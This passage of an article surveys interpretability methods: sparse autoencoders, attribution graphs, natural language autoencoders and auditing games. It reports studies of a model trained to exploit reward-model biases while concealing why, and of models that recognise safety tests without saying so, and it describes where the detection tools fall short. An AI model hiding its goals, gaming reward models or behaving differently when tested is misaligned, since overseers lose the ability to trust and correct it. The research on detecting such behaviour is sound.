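A dictionary might divide such contrasts into parts that are easier to describe. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on better and worse lines from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Some entries had to take similar values on both lines, and the others had to avoid being active on both. Poupart found entries that seemed to represent protecting a piece or threatening with a rook. But a classifier that used the contrasting entries to pick out better lines had a precision of only 57.5%,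 compared with 54.1% for one that used the shared entries, so the training had barely separated the two kinds. Both examples were also hand-picked and are familiar chess ideas.

### Attribution graphs

An ordinary circuit analysis needs a task, a set of counterfactual prompts and a guess about what the parts do. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, reduced these requirements with attribution graphs. They first train a dictionary, much like a sparse autoencoder's, that breaks the model's computation into entries people can name. They then run the model on a single prompt and use gradients to estimate how much each active entry contributes to later entries and to the output. This gives them a diagram of named steps from the prompt to the answer.

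Peng and colleagues describe two of the findings. In the first, Claude Haiku 3.5 continued a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". An entry for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Changing these representations changed what the model wrote, which supports the conclusion that it plans the rhyme in advance. One might have guessed instead that it writes most of the second line and then looks for a rhyme.

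The other finding was about how the model added 36 and 59. One entry represented sums whose last digit is 5, another represented adding something near 40 to something near 50, and together they gave 95. A researcher who expected the model to add as people do on paper would have looked for a carried 1, a variable that MIB's tests had little success in finding.

The poem result depended on the entries being precise. If the "rabbit" entry had responded to all animals, the researchers could not have told whether the model had chosen its rhyme or was still processing a sentence about a hungry creature. Someone also had to pick the poem, because an attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt and can reveal an unexpected mechanism only on a prompt somebody thought worth examining.

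### Natural language autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs both describe an activation in terms of a fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary sentences. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

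‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers never specify what a description should mention. If mentioning a user's nationality helps the reconstructor, training rewards the verbaliser for including it.

This formula does not require the description to make sense to a person, and in some early experiments the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The descriptions then accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. Nobody labels activations with concepts, so the method is unsupervised in that sense, but it starts from another model's guesses about what activations contain.

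The most convincing discovery concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The word did not seem to be the cause, because the descriptions referred to Russian well before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had settled on Russian as the user's first language. The researchers then suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

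Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought of the right question to ask a supervised method. They also point out that a spontaneous mention of Russian is better evidence than a "yes" from a model asked about Russian, because the question suggests an answer.

They repeated the poem experiment on Opus 4.6 and again found "rabbit" at the end of the first line. They then edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They made a steering vector from this contrast pair of descriptions by subtracting the reconstructor's output for the original from its output for the edited one. When they steered with it, the model ended the poem in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

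The main weakness is that descriptions contain false statements. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims about the text didn't fall with more training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. A reader can check claims about the text against the original, but can't check claims about what the model is planning this way.

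The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Overly powerful probes have the same problem. Given an activation that represents only "carrot" and "poem", the verbaliser could infer "rabbit" by itself. The steering experiment makes that unlikely in this case, but most descriptions don't come with such a test.

The method can also miss things. Anthropic uses it to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026), descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations contained such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The model never mentioned being tested in the coding runs. In a blackmail test, however, the descriptions contained fewer signs than the model's own written reasoning.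 The researchers had examined only 50 tokens from each response, and even the descriptions for tokens right next to an explicit mention of the test gave no sign of it. They recommend using these rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model recognises a test.

### Finding a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the researchers know the answer, they can compare tools fairly.

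Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study. The model's training data included invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The biases included a liking for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide the reason. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, so listing the habits wasn't enough.

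| Access to training data | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Natural language autoencoder | Won 12–15% of the time |
| None | Other tools, including a sparse autoencoder | Won less than 3% of the time |
| All training data | Sparse autoencoder added to search | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Natural language autoencoder added to search | Won more often |
| Only the data from the first stage, which contained the invented documents | Search alone | Did well, and adding a natural language autoencoder gave no benefit |

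The sparse autoencoder's failure complicates the claim that such tools are best at discovering unknown concepts, because this task required finding one. The autoencoder had entries for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work on the same model, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. A discovery tool that must be trained on data containing the secret is much less useful for finding a real one, because nobody would know what data to include.

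The natural language autoencoder's training data didn't include the documents either. But researchers had built it from copies of the model under investigation, which had already learned what the documents said. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training the autoencoder drew out this knowledge. The layer mattered too, since a version trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

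The agent still succeeded in only 12–15% of runs. The researchers also changed the earlier study's scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's activations, which they thought the old rules undervalued. The change applied to every tool, but it probably helped the one that produces such evidence in plain sentences.

*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gives an AI agent different sets of tools for investigating them. The agent succeeded most often with simpler tools that helped it question a model through prompts, without looking at activations. Some tools produced accurate hypotheses that the agent failed to use well. A low success rate can therefore be due to the agent as well as the tool, and a better agent might change the ranking.

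Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually plant them through narrow extra training, that results can vary considerably with how they are planted, and that nobody knows whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. A tool did help in one natural case, the Russian replies, but one case can't show how often tools would help.

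### The work left for people

Unsupervised methods don't require the researcher to name a concept first, but someone still chooses the data, and that choice affects what the method can find. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* measures this effect by training sparse autoencoders on five collections of text. Any two of the resulting dictionaries share between 26% and 59% of their entries. For principal components, the overlap is mostly zero and never above 15%, so the shared entries are unlikely to be accidental. But a large part of each dictionary still depends on the text used to train it.

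Dictionaries trained on the same data also differ, even if only the random numbers used to start training change. Size also affects which entries a dictionary contains. About 70% of the entries in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary up to 131,000. The paper's explanation is that a small dictionary has room only for the most common features and may merge some that often occur together. If this is right, an entry found in several dictionaries deserves more trust than one found in only one, and a concept missing from one dictionary may appear in a larger one.

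Naming the output also still takes work, but at a different stage. A researcher using a probe starts with a name and has to check that the direction matches it, while one using a sparse autoencoder starts with a dictionary entry and has to find a name that fits. AlphaZero's concepts never got satisfactory names, and the grandmasters had to learn them from examples. A natural language autoencoder supplies the words itself, which saves time but makes it easier to accept a fluent description that is wrong.

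Researchers usually check these outputs with methods that start from a hypothesis. In one case, a code execution tool had been rigged to return 492 for an arithmetic problem, but Opus 4.6 ignored it and reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that an "ends in 91" entry was already active as the model read the question and later outweighed the tool's result. Once a description has suggested a concept, a researcher can also write contrast pairs for it, train a probe or patch the relevant activations.

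Compute limits how widely anyone can search. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. In a longer transcript, someone has to choose which passages to describe.
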